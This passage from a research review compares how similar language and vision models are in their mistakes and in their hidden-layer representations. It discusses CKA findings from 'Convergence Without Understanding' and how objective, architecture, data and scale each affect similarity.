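They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models support this, because the two Falcon models were the most similar pair despite their different designs. But among the instruction-tuned models, the Falcon transformer was closer to other developers' transformers than to Falcon Mamba, which is evidence against the conclusion. Accuracy may explain some of this, because more accurate models tend to share more mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, the instruction-tuned Falcon3 transformer scored 41% and its Mamba counterpart 34%.

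Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

### Hidden layers and answers in the same models

*Convergence Without Understanding* directly compares the hidden layers and answers of 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study infers how similarly they reason from three measures rather than a single score: whether their answers match, how similar their late layers are, and whether information the models share affects their answers.

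Its first finding is that models' representations were more alike on problems the models tended to fail. Among the 14 models in the main comparison, linear CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The paper links this to attention, which was more spread out on hard problems and so might average out differences between models. The gap in CKA persisted after the two largest models were added and also appeared in four models without instruction tuning.

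The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, almost absent for commonsense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that few methods solve an arithmetic problem, so models that succeed have to work similarly, but they did not test this explanation.

CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). These scores are hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline, because chance can inflate CKA considerably when a comparison covers only a few hundred problems. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between hard and easy problems, because the difference also appeared with mutual nearest neighbours (0.645 against 0.584). The results give no sign that higher similarity goes with matching answers, but they are only weak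 evidence for the opposite.

The second finding is that the models' representations were much less similar in later layers. The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as the models processing the input similarly and then reasoning differently. However, another comparison in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Wolfram and Schein also found no such drop in late layers, though they used mutual k-NN and ordinary web text.

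For the third finding, the researchers trained a classifier to predict one model's correctness and applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this signal from a model's activations changed only 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a larger test on problems that most models solved. The paper concludes that models share information about correctness but barely use it. A signal that predicts whether an answer will be right need not contain the facts or steps that produce the answer, so the test gives little evidence about whether models use the rest of what they share.

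### The four factors in behaviour and representation

Behavioural and representational evidence broadly agree on the effect of the objective. At similar accuracy, changing the objective separated image models' errors more than changing the architecture did, and Shekhar and colleagues and Ciernik and colleagues found that the objective also affected representations more than the architecture did. The two kinds of evidence disagree about contrastive and supervised networks, whose late layers differ by CKA even though the networks tend to misclassify the same images.

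Architecture usually has a modest effect on both representations and behaviour, but some tests can miss a large effect on behaviour. Pythia and Mamba place many of the same inputs near each other, yet they differ greatly in how well they retrieve facts from long texts. Short multiple-choice questions would hardly reveal this difference.

The evidence on data is less consistent. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that errors differed most between models trained on different datasets. Ciernik and colleagues found that data had little effect on similarity, but their survey left out models with narrow training data. In Mutlu's digit networks, different training histories left lasting differences in representation even though accuracy was nearly equal.

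Scale is hard to separate from capability in the language model studies. Similarity in both behaviour and representation tends to rise with capability, but the evidence on shared mistakes compares language models with each other, while most of the work on representations and capability compares language models with vision models. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured hidden layers. The weights of Goel and colleagues' 130 models are public, so researchers could compute both CAPA and calibrated mutual k-NN for the same pairs. This would test whether, among equally accurate models, those with more similar representations also make more of the same mistakes.
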